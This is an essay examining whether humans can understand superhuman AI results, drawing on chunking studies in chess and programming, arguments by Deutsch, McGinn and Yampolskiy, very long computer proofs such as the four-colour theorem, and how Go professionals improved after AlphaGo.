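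Yudkowsky's own account of colour vision includes an example of people understanding something they cannot perceive. The human eye has three kinds of colour receptor, but the way natural surfaces reflect light varies along roughly five to seven dimensions. As a result, some surfaces that reflect light differently look the same colour to people. Researchers discovered this by measuring the light and analysing the numbers, and they can describe the differences even though they can't see them.

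A harder case for the optimist is a machine that perceives something without having an argument for it, as people recognise a friend's face without being able to list their reasons. *Singularity Analysis*, an early discussion of the codic cortex, describes a hypothetical player who combines the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. This player would wonder how to get a queen to some square, and the computer part of him would automatically search a million moves in a fraction of a second. He could tell other people his move, but his reasons would depend on positions he had never consciously considered. Other people could check the move with a search of their own, but to understand why it worked they would need a shorter reason, which might not exist.

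### Two replies

In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*, J. Storrs Hall replied to Yudkowsky that people get better at programming by inventing ideas. He joked about a programmer who wrote thousands of lines of working code every day until he learned about loops. Hall had punched his own first 10,000 lines into paper cards, and later needed only a few lines for what had once filled a box of cards. He saw no reason why improving a mind with new ideas should work less well than rearranging its hardware.

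Hall agreed that computers are much faster than people at the bookkeeping in programming. But he thought the hard part was designing new concepts and understanding the program's subject matter, and that being better at bookkeeping would not make computers better at this. The argument is weak as a prediction about machines, because they could become good at designing concepts in some other way, but it is more convincing about what people can understand. If the difficult part of a program is a new concept, people may be able to learn it, and it can save a reader as much work as it saves the writer, as a loop does when it replaces a thousand lines.

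A reader of *Hard Takeoff*, an essay on self-improving AI in which Yudkowsky repeated the comparison with a painter, raised a different objection. The reader thought that acquired skill matters more than an inborn sense, and argued that painting with a brush is not a natural skill either, that artists have to learn their eye for colour, and that computers paint well, citing the video game *Crysis*. Somebody replied that computers do this with dedicated graphics hardware, and that an ordinary processor could not keep up. But another commenter pointed out that ordinary processors could already run games that were seven or eight years old, and would probably manage *Crysis* in another eight.

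Dedicated hardware such as a graphics chip provides speed, but an ordinary processor can compute all the same images. If an evolved sense is like a graphics chip, people without one will understand code slowly but can still understand it eventually. The physicist David Deutsch claims something close to this about human minds in general. But a person has only one lifetime, which may not be long enough to understand a given result.

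### Mathematicians who cannot see

Mathematics differs from programming in that people have some evolved abilities that help with it. Infants already have a sense of quantity, and Amalric and colleagues cite evidence that people have basic geometrical skills even without schooling. In *Le rôle de l’éducation et de l’expérience visuelle dans l’intuition géométrique*, Dehaene (2024) adds that sensitivity to regular shapes, such as squares, seems to be universal among humans. But these abilities cover rough quantities and simple figures, not concepts such as compact topological groups.

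Advanced mathematics seems more likely to depend on vision than on any other sense. Einstein described the elements of his thought as visual and muscular. If mathematicians need visual experience, people's senses might limit the mathematics they can understand. Amalric and colleagues tested this with three blind men who work in mathematics or computer science. One was born blind, one became blind gradually between the ages of 3 and 10, and one became blind at 11. They judged the same spoken statements as the 15 sighted mathematicians in the earlier study.

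| Percentage correct | Advanced mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Blind from age 3–10 | 67 | 63 |
| Blind from age 11 | 79 | 73 |
| Blind from birth | 44 | 64 |
| 15 sighted mathematicians | 63 | 65 |

The man who was blind from birth found the advanced statements difficult, but his training may explain this better than his blindness. He wrote his doctorate on lambda calculus, a part of logic and computer science, and worked as a research engineer, while the statements came from other branches of mathematics. In a second experiment with simpler statements, he got 83% right on geometry and the other two blind participants got 100% and 88%, compared with 80% for the sighted group.

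All three men used some of the same brain areas as the sighted mathematicians. Their occipital cortex, which normally handles vision, was also more active for mathematics than for other subjects. Amalric and colleagues suggest that the men were either forming mental images or using this cortex for a new purpose.

Three people is a very small sample, and two of them could see for part of their childhood. There are stronger examples in history. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight in his first year and became Lucasian professor of mathematics at Cambridge. Bernard Morin, who was also blind, first constructed a sphere eversion, which turns a sphere inside out by letting its surface pass through itself without creasing and is among the most visual constructions in mathematics.

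The cases of blind mathematicians count against the idea that people can't understand a subject if they lack the sense that seems best suited to it. They don't directly refute Yudkowsky's comparison, because his painter has no visual cortex, while blind mathematicians have one and also know about space from touch and movement.

People can also learn to use their vision to work with large numbers, for which they have no inborn sense. In abacus-based mental calculation, they learn to do sums on an imagined abacus. According to *The Effects of Long-term Abacus Training on Topological Properties*, experts in this method rely more on a visual and spatial strategy for number tasks, and less on language, than other people do. People with the training also scored higher on a mathematics test than those without it.

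### How practice becomes perception

Yudkowsky also observed that people read a program line by line and, unless it is very small, lose track of how the lines relate to its purpose. This happens because working (short-term) memory is limited. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven items, and later estimates are often lower.

The limit on short-term memory applies to chunks, so how much a person can remember depends on what they already know. The sixteen digits 1914193919892001 are too many for most people to remember after one look. Someone who recognizes them as the years 1914, 1939, 1989 and 2001 has only four chunks to remember.

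In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. On the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

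So the master did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon suggested that short-term memory holds about five chunks, and that a master's chunk may contain four or five pieces. The player would keep a label for each chunk in short-term memory and use it to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory. Chessprogramming Wiki gives the example of a castled king with its rook, a bishop and three pawns. Even a mediocre player can remember these six pieces as one chunk, while a beginner has to remember each one separately.

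Chase and Simon also tested the players on nine positions in which no exchange of pieces was under way. The master recalled 81% of the pieces, the amateur 49% and the beginner 33%. The master recognised four of the nine positions from games he knew, but he recalled those only slightly better (83%) than the rest (79%). This suggests that he relied on patterns that occur in many games rather than on memory of particular games.

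The experiment had only three players, but it confirmed earlier work by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in which masters and grandmasters could replace nearly every piece. However, Chessprogramming Wiki reports that more recent research found masters slightly better than weaker players on random boards too, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

Chase and Simon concluded that years of practice turn slow, conscious reasoning into fast, unconscious perception. This supports the reader who thought acquired skill matters more than an inborn sense. Yudkowsky himself wrote that Kasparov has no chess cortex, only a visual cortex and extremely powerful concepts about the positions he sees. But a chessboard is visible, so a player can use the visual system. A programmer can see the text of a program but not what it does when it runs, so it's less obvious that programmers can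 learn to perceive code this way.

### Programmers and scrambled programs

In *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981) repeated the chess experiment with code. In each of five trials, 53 people studied a 31-line program in the language ALGOL W for two minutes, then wrote down what they remembered. Half of them saw the program with its lines in random order.

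With the normal program, experts recalled about 18 lines on the last attempt, compared with about 13 for people who had just finished a first course and about 7 for beginners. With the scrambled program, experts and beginners did not differ significantly in recall. The experts were especially good at remembering groups of lines that work together, such as a loop that exchanges two values.

In a second experiment, McKeithen and colleagues had people memorise 21 words of the programming language and recall them many times, then used the order of recall to work out which words each person grouped together. Beginners often grouped words by spelling or made up a story with them, as in TRUE IS REAL THEN FALSE. The experts grouped them by their use in programs, and their groupings were similar. So experts have formed new associations in place of the everyday English ones that beginners start with.

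The evidence is weaker than for chess. Only three experts saw each version of the program, so the lack of a significant difference on scrambled code is weak evidence on its own. But skill made significantly more difference with the normal program than with the scrambled one, which does support the idea of chunks. In *What's in a chunk?*, a thesis at Leiden University, Nicole de Groot tried a similar experiment online with the modern language Java and found only marginally significant effects. The change of method may matter more than the change of language, since her participants typed their answers into an editor under time pressure.

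### Large results and a small memory

Chunks can contain other chunks. Solving the ten-disc Hanoi puzzle takes 1,023 moves, far too many to hold in mind. But someone who treats "move the upper nine discs" as one chunk needs to remember only three steps, and can divide that chunk in the same way. If a person can hold five chunks, and each contains five smaller ones, then two levels cover 25 items and four levels cover 625. A small working memory therefore does not set a fixed limit on the size of a program or proof someone can understand.

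This works only if the parts are fairly independent. A player can move the upper nine discs without thinking about the largest one, because any disc may rest on it. If the largest disc got in the way, the player would have to think about all ten together, and treating the nine as one chunk would not help.

People also need time to learn the chunks. The experts McKeithen and colleagues tested had more than 2,000 hours of programming experience. Much of an expert's advantage may disappear when a machine produces something in an unfamiliar style. Chase and Simon's chess master complained about positions that looked "unreasonable", and a machine's proof might look that way to a mathematician. But the steps of a valid proof, unlike the lines of a scrambled program, fit together for a reason, so a mathematician who keeps studying them may find new chunks.

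A program or proof would be hardest to understand if nearly every part depended on nearly every other. Human programmers try to avoid writing such code because they would soon be unable to repair it. A machine that could keep track of hundreds of parts at once would not need to avoid it for that reason.

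## Could some mathematics be beyond any person's understanding?

People have small memories and short lives, which makes some results hard for them to understand. A stronger claim is that no person could understand certain results, however long they studied. The physicist David Deutsch denies this. He calls people *universal explainers*, meaning that they can understand any explanation that any other being could. The philosopher Colin McGinn and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy have argued that human understanding has limits. Logicians have also proved that some theorems have no proof short enough for anyone to read.

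### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch gave his reasons to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, starting with hardware. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that brains are universal in this sense, so a machine's hardware can be better than a person's only in speed and memory. He told the investor Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files II*, that visitors from Alpha Centauri could have faster computers with more memory, "but that's it". People could also catch up by using the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

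Deutsch then considers the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that aliens may comprehend something beyond quantum mechanics that people can't, just as apes can't comprehend quantum mechanics. On this view, more memory wouldn't help people, because only the aliens' brains are suited to the concept. Deutsch replies that any special part of a brain must be a computer that exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest. An artificial device could send the same signals, so a person fitted with one could have the concept.

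This reply is about people with additions to their brains, but someone who asks whether mathematicians will understand a machine's proof usually means mathematicians as they are now. Most people would say that a proof was beyond mathematicians if they needed a new brain part to understand it.

Deutsch thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody made the right intricate changes to its neurons, yet no ape understands algebra, so universal hardware can't be what sets people apart either. His argument depends mostly on a claim about software, that human minds can build any concept from the ones they already have. Patel challenged this with a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of Americans could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that these people, except those with brain damage, lack knowledge and a certain culture. He compared them to a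 friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it.

Deutsch doesn't claim to have a proof. When Patel asked about the related idea that every interesting problem is soluble, Deutsch called it a philosophical theory that no experiment could refute. He argues that anyone who declares something impossible should explain why, and that the explanations so far have been bad. This is a reasonable demand, but someone could still give a good explanation.

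### Computing without understanding

The main objection to Deutsch is that people can carry out a computation without understanding it. With enough time and paper, a person can run any program by hand. For example, someone who finds square roots by an old method taught in schools may have little understanding of it.

You can find the square root of 1369 by first splitting its digits into pairs, 13 and 69. The largest whole number whose square is at most 13 is 3, so the root's first digit is 3. Subtracting 9 from 13 leaves 4, and writing the next pair after the 4 gives 469. You then double the 3 to get 6, and look for a digit to write after the 6 so that the new number times that digit is 469. The digit is 7, because $67\times7=469$, so the square root is 37.

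Many pupils learned to do this without knowing why it works. The reason is that

$$(30+7)^2=30^2+(2\cdot30+7)\cdot7.$$

The 3 stands for 30, so the first subtraction removes 900, and the remaining 469 has to equal $(60+7)\cdot7$. Someone who sees this can rebuild the method after forgetting it, and can work out a similar one for cube roots. Someone who only follows the rule might do a thousand square roots without seeing it.

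A defender of Deutsch could say that an explanation has to be in the person's mind and not just on paper. That seems right, but then the universality of computers no longer supports Deutsch's conclusion. Universality guarantees only that people can carry out the steps of any program, and some programs, unlike the square-root method, may have no reason behind them that a person can hold in mind.

### McGinn's cognitive closure

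In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't enable it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats can't, and people can grasp some things that monkeys can't. Human minds evolved too, so he thought some things are probably closed to them. These things could still be real and have natural explanations.

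McGinn's main example was how the brain produces consciousness. People know about consciousness from introspection and about the brain from perception, and he argued that neither could lead them to the concept that connects the two.

Because people can define new terms, write them down and teach them to others, which rats and monkeys can't, the comparison with animals is only suggestive. McGinn also needs the premise that people's ways of forming concepts have gaps that no definition can fill. He has an argument for this in the case of consciousness, but it is harder to find one for mathematics, where people define most new concepts in terms of older ones. If a machine uses a new concept in a Lean proof, the definition must be there too, and a person can trace it back to a few basic notions. People are therefore unlikely to lack an idea they need to understand a mathematical concept, but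 they might still fail to understand it if its definition ran to a million lines and nobody could divide it into sensible parts.

People could find evidence that a concept is beyond human understanding, even though nobody could explain the concept to them. Suppose machines used the same definition to solve one problem after another, while mathematicians who had studied it for decades could still only check the results. Cognitive closure would then be a plausible explanation for the mathematicians' failure to understand it.

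### Yampolskiy's incomprehensibility argument

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) goes further than McGinn and presents the limit as an impossibility result. He argues that advanced AI systems will make some decisions that they can't explain both accurately and comprehensibly, and that no human will completely understand a fully accurate explanation of those decisions. His arguments vary a good deal in strength.

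Yampolskiy compares explaining a decision to compressing a file. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the whole system but keep everything relevant to the decision. Some files can't be compressed without loss: there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ zeros and ones but only $2^n-1$ shorter strings, so no lossless method can shorten them all. In his example, a neural network uses a hundred facts about a person to decide on a mortgage. An explanation that includes only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

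This argument assumes that an explanation must leave nothing out. By that standard, a doctor who traces a fever to an infection hasn't explained the fever, because she has left out most of what happened in the patient's body. Yampolskiy himself accepts that people can't fully explain their own decisions. The argument is also about the process inside the machine, and people can understand a proof without understanding that process.

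His argument from intelligence tests is weaker. Nobody has ever scored above 250 on an IQ test, so he predicts that people will be unable to understand concepts that require a higher score. But IQ compares people with each other. The usual scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 250 is ten standard deviations above average. We would not expect to find such a person among eight billion, even if everyone could eventually understand everything.

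Yampolskiy also uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in a given formal system. He reasons that if explanations are like proofs, some decisions have no explanation. However, a machine working in that system can't prove those statements either, so they aren't cases where it has a proof that people fail to understand.

In another argument, Yampolskiy likens people to simple types of computing machine, which can't recognise some patterns that more powerful types can. He imagines a machine that can hold a trillion items in short-term memory, compared with about seven for a person. But he concedes that people would in theory be in the same class as the machine if they had infinite time. He and Deutsch therefore largely agree that machines will differ from people in speed and memory. They disagree about how much this matters,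 though it could matter a great deal to someone with one lifetime and no implants.

His best argument is that an ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that the decision is correct, and that such a proof may be too long for anyone to read and check. This argument rests on a theorem, unlike the one from IQ.

### Theorems with enormously long proofs

A formal system has a finite alphabet, some axioms and some rules of inference, and a program can test whether any string of symbols is a proof in it. People can express almost all of current mathematics in one such system, the standard axioms of set theory. In any consistent system strong enough for basic arithmetic, even the shortest proofs of some theorems are vastly longer than the theorems' statements.

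To see why, suppose that a computable function $f$ put a limit on the length of proofs, so that every theorem of $n$ symbols had a proof of at most $f(n)$ symbols. The function could grow as fast as we like, provided that a program could calculate it. Then a program could decide whether any statement is a theorem:

1. Count the symbols in the statement and calculate $f(n)$.
2. List all strings of at most $f(n)$ symbols. There are finitely many.
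3. Test whether each string is a proof of the statement.
4. Answer "yes" if one of them is, and otherwise "no".

The answer "no" would be reliable, even if the search took longer than the age of the universe, because every theorem would have a proof somewhere on the list.

But no program can decide this for every statement, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936. The system can express the claim that a given program eventually stops, and it can prove every such claim that is true, because a complete record of the program's run serves as a proof. If the system never proves a false claim of this kind, a program that could recognise theorems could also tell which programs stop, and Turing proved that no program can do that. So $f$ doesn't exist, and for any computable limit, some theorem has no proof within it.

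### How a stronger system shortens proofs

In *On the Length of Proofs* (1936), Gödel announced his *speed-up* result, that some of these proofs become much shorter in a stronger system. He considered a series of systems. The first deals with numbers, the next also with sets of numbers, the next with sets of those sets, and so on. Each system can prove some theorems that the one before it can't. It also shortens the proofs of some theorems that the one before it already proves, and no computable function limits how much shorter they get.

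A sentence that refers to itself shows how this can happen. Let $S$ be a consistent system that is strong enough for arithmetic, and consider the following sentence, which logicians know how to express in it:

*This sentence has no proof in $S$ with fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols.*

Suppose the sentence had a proof in $S$ with fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols. Then $S$ could verify that proof symbol by symbol, and so could prove that the sentence was false. That would make $S$ inconsistent, contrary to our assumption. The sentence therefore has no such proof, which means it is true. The system $S$ can prove it too, by going through all the strings with fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols and finding that none of them is a proof of the sentence. But every proof of the sentence in $S$ has at least $10^{100}$ symbols, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

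If we add the axiom that $S$ is consistent, the argument of the last paragraph becomes a proof in this stronger system, and a fully formal version of it would fit in a book.

Anyone who has followed the argument knows why the sentence is true, although nobody could write out a proof of it in $S$. The length of the shortest proof in one system is therefore a poor guide to what people can understand, because they can adopt new axioms if they have good reason to believe them. New concepts can also make a proof easier to grasp without any new axiom, as the Gaussian integers do for sums of two squares. But a stronger system also has theorems whose shortest proofs are enormously long.

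### Why this doesn't settle the question

The proof-length theorem shows that difficult cases exist, but not that they include anything mathematicians want to know. The sentence about its own proofs is interesting only as an example. Mathematicians mostly choose questions connected to ideas they already have, and the answers to those questions may be more likely than most statements to have short proofs.

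In *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) started from the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is a theorem. They used this to argue that open questions would remain difficult for computers for essentially the same reason as for people. The Riemann hypothesis was one of the open questions they listed, and two years later the Lean community certified a machine proof of it. The fact that no method can decide every statement gives little information about how difficult a particular one is.

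Machines can't write out a proof of $10^{100}$ symbols either. The proofs that could give machines an advantage over people are those that a computer can produce but a person can't read. Someone who read 50 pages a day for 50 years would read about 900,000 pages, or nearly three billion characters. Computers have already produced proofs tens of thousands of times longer than that.

### The four-colour theorem

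The four-colour theorem has a simple statement but a very long proof. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Mathematicians usually represent the map by drawing a point for each region and joining two points if their regions share a border.

The known proofs start by supposing that the theorem is false and taking a smallest map that needs a fifth colour. Suppose this map had a point with only three neighbours. Without that point, the map would be smaller, so four colours would be enough. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving one for the missing point, so the map would not need a fifth colour. An arrangement that can't occur in a smallest counterexample is called *reducible*. To finish the proof, mathematicians need an *unavoidable set*, a list of arrangements, at least one of which must occur in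 any smallest counterexample. If every arrangement on the list is reducible, there is no counterexample.

Alfred Kempe tried this in 1879 with a very short list of cases, since every map has a point with at most five neighbours. In 1890, Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five neighbours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the plan in 1976 with a list of 1,936 arrangements, which they checked by computer and later reduced to 1,482.

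Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997), in *The Four-Colour Theorem*, reduced the number of arrangements to 633. They first tried to read the 1976 proof but soon gave up, partly because they would have had to enter about 1,400 graphs into a computer by hand. As far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of the part meant to be checked by people. They replaced the more than 300 rules in that part with 32, and estimated that a person could verify the new version in a few months. But the proof that the arrangements are reducible still needs a computer. The largest arrangements have a ring of 14 edges around them, and each edge can have one of three labels, so the ring has $3^{14}$, or almost 4.8 million, possible labellings.

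*A shorter proof of the Four Colour Theorem* (Feghali, 2024) offered a 13-page pen-and-paper proof, but mathematicians do not appear to have accepted it. In Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), the graph theorist Carsten Thomassen was still hoping for a proof that doesn't need a computer. There is no sign that an AI system has found such a proof either.

Thomassen helped produce the newest proof, which has far more cases. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,202 arrangements. An earlier proof, *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), also used more than 633, so that it could rely only on the simplest kind of reducibility.

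The number of cases is a misleading measure of progress here. Previous proofs showed that a map has at least one place where it can be simplified. Inoue and colleagues showed that the number of these places grows in proportion to the map's size, and that a program can simplify many of them at once. The program can therefore colour a map of $n$ regions in roughly $n\log n$ steps instead of $n^2$. For a million regions, ignoring constant factors, this is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion. According to Quanta Magazine, the team is now trying to use the same techniques for maps on other surfaces, such as a doughnut.

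People have therefore understood the plan of the proof and begun to extend it, although nobody has followed every step. They still can't say why all the arrangements on the list are reducible, except by citing the computer's check of each one.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

The proof for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is much longer. The problem is whether one can divide the positive whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which $a^2+b^2=c^2$. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that this is impossible even for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, though it is possible for those up to 7,824.

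A smaller problem shows what such a proof is like. The task is to colour the numbers from 1 to 5 red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy $a+b=c$, where $a$ and $b$ may be equal. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue, because $1+1=2$, and 4 must be red, because $2+2=4$. Since $1+3=4$ and $1+4=5$, both 3 and 5 must be blue. But then 2, 3 and 5 are all blue, and $2+3=5$. If 1 is blue, the same argument applies with the colours swapped, so no colouring works.

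A computer makes similar deductions about Pythagorean triples. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. Often nothing follows from the colours already chosen, and the computer has to try both colours for another number. Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases and then into billions of smaller ones. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof fills almost 200 terabytes. If each byte were a character, reading it at 50 pages a day would take more than 70,000 people their whole working lives. Heule and colleagues also published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes from which anyone can reconstruct the proof. Reading that version would still take about 25 people their whole working lives.

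*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check by a formally verified program. The reconstructed proof took up 175 terabytes, or 389 after the researchers converted it to a more detailed format, and checking it took 2,608 days of processor time. There is little reason to doubt the result, and a schoolchild could follow almost any single deduction in the proof, but Heule and colleagues write that proofs of this kind are, to a human, "a giant heap of random information".

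Whether people can understand the theorem may depend on which part they want to explain. Issai Schur proved in 1916 that the $a+b=c$ problem becomes impossible for any fixed number of colours once the list of numbers is long enough. His proof is short enough for a student to learn. But Heule needed a proof of about two petabytes, ten times as long as the one for Pythagorean triples, to show that five colours first fail at 161. There may also be a short proof that two groups must eventually fail for Pythagorean triples, and people could probably understand it. A short explanation of why they fail at exactly 7,825 would be more surprising, because that may just be where thousands of overlapping triples happen to leave no valid way to split the numbers.

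Nobody has shown that this theorem or the four-colour theorem has no short proof. A program could in principle search through all proofs of up to ten pages, but there are far too many. Both theorems are therefore only candidates for mathematics that people can check but never fully grasp.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem meant changing the concept of proof. He said mathematicians expect a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can go through it from beginning to end and be convinced. Nobody had gone through the computer's part of the four-colour proof. Mathematicians accepted it because they trusted the machine and its program, much as a physicist trusts an instrument, and Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rested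 partly on an experiment.

Tymoczko compared appealing to a computer in a proof to a story about mathematicians on Mars. One of them, Simon, is so brilliant that the others begin to accept results because he has announced them, and "Simon says" becomes a legitimate step in a proof. Tymoczko thought the two kinds of appeal had the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

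The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to find out whether it is one, but that this doesn't make surveyability part of what a proof is. On his view, Appel and Haken introduced a new way of checking proofs without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that traditional proofs rely on experience too. A mathematician doing a long calculation by hand must trust her memory and her notes, and she may well make more mistakes than a computer. The case for trusting the machine became stronger in 2005, when Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem that a small kernel could check.

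These replies are convincing about checking, but they leave open how much of such a proof a person can grasp. A long proof doesn't always demand much more understanding than a short one. Robertson and colleagues thought using a computer might be "a necessary evil", but were more disturbed by how complicated the part of the 1976 proof meant for human readers was. In their own proof, one procedure deals with all 633 arrangements, so a reader who understands why it works gains little from going through them one by one. A proof of the same length with a new idea on every page would take far longer to understand, even if a person could learn each idea.

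## What have people learned from superhuman chess and Go programs?

Chess and Go players have had longer than anyone else to learn from superhuman programs. Within about ten years of Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov in 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers were stronger than any human player. In Go, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and from 2017 anyone could download a program of similar strength. Professionals have good reason to study these programs, and their games are recorded move by move, so researchers can measure whether the players have improved.

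People had plenty to learn, at least in Go. Players measure strength with Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, while no person has been rated above 3,900. By the usual formula, a player rated 3,900 should expect to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

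A move is harder to learn from than a proof because it comes with no argument. The best-known example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it. Commentators could see the move and the program's estimate of its winning chances, but had to work out for themselves why the move was good.

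### Did Go players improve?

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves by Go professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each of the first 60 moves of a game, they used the superhuman program KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have chosen, then compared the two. By this measure, professionals improved little in the first 66 years and a good deal after 2016.

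Players could have done this by memorising the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would not help. The roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved, but players might have memorised good moves that another program prefers. The later moves are better evidence. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the data had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 improved too. So did players' replies just after an opponent left the program's preferred line.

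The study also looked at the first move in each game that created a new sequence of moves. Before superhuman programs, these new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse. New moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. The larger improvement in new moves suggests that players weren't only copying, since they had nothing to copy when they made those moves.

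*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment involving Korean Go players. Some were in the army when the new programs came out and had no access to them. They did not improve significantly, while players who had access did. This makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't establish.

It is less clear how much the improvement matters. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player who blogs as TuesdayBornWhale (2025) disagrees with Shin and colleagues and thinks their data show a minimal effect on human performance. Shin and colleagues' study also covers only the opening and early middle of the game, and a professional game often lasts more than 200 moves.

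Memory may explain more of the opening than tests for it suggest. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner, called *joseki*, which can recur even when the whole-board position is new. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined these sequences in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, defining a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. After Leela, a strong Go program, became public in February 2017, the patterns professionals had used most often quickly became less popular. The new favourite had been almost unknown before, and its share rose to 18.7%.

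The professionals' openings also became more alike. For about 15 years, the four most common opening patterns made up between 8% and 13% of the total. Their share then rose as high as 37%. Players spent less time on these opening moves and more on the later stages, where they could not prepare with a program. Players seem to have learned answers in advance, which is a sensible way to win but doesn't require knowing why the answers are right.

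The strongest players changed the most. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that because the programs don't explain their moves, only very good players can understand them and know how to continue. This is plausible, but the strongest players may also have better memories or spend more time with the programs, and the data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

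### Why chess players gained less

The chess programs based on neural networks that arrived in the late 2010s made no visible difference to the best players. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021 by the top 20 players, the top 20 juniors and the top 20 seniors. The best players improved gradually over the period, and juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet had become common. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero his hero in 2019 and said it had changed his style. His moves in 2018 and 2019 were among his most accurate, but not quite as accurate as those in the early 2010s.

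The most likely reason is that chess players could already learn from superhuman programs. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the best older chess programs were rated about 3,050 Elo and the best people about 2,850, and that the new programs raised the machine rating by fewer than 30 points. The best Go program before AlphaGo was rated only about 2,000, far below the best professionals, so Go players had no program they could usefully learn from until there was one that could beat all of them.

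The top chess players' accuracy rose together with the strength of the best program over 36 years, with a correlation of 0.75. This does not establish that the older programs caused the gradual improvement, because two things that both rise over the same period will usually correlate strongly even if neither causes the other.

### What top players can explain

Go players can improve by learning from AI without being able to explain its moves. Michelle Kim asked professionals about this for *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (MIT Technology Review, February 2026), which is quoted at length in a 2026 TalkChess forum thread started by smatovic. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, told her that top players "haven't yet been able to deduce the general principles behind AI moves". One leading player said that learning from AI involved developing "a gut feeling"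 more than reasoning through each move. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after his defeat, had learned Go as an art and did not consider copying moves from an answer key to be art.

These remarks fit the measurements better than they first seem to. Players can study a machine's games, as they would a master's, and develop the fast perception that Chase and Simon described. Long before 2016, players had a good deal of knowledge they couldn't put into words, but a student who didn't understand a master's move could at least ask the master. Players who learn from a machine have nobody who can put what they learn into words for them.

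People have still learned some ideas from these programs. *Game Changer* (2019), by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, describes recurring themes in AlphaZero's chess games, such as advancing the rook's pawn towards the enemy king. Other players can understand and use that idea. But such themes don't tell players when to use them, which Nam presumably expected a general principle to do.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo. According to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (羊城晚报, 2026), he had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game and said afterwards that an unexpected third move had made all his preparation useless. He then won the next two (권준영, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). After ten years of study, he could therefore beat the program,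 but only from a position already in his favour.

### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

Players who study a program's games can find only the ideas they notice, but researchers can also look for ideas inside the program. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many human chess concepts correspond to something in AlphaZero's network, even though it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game.

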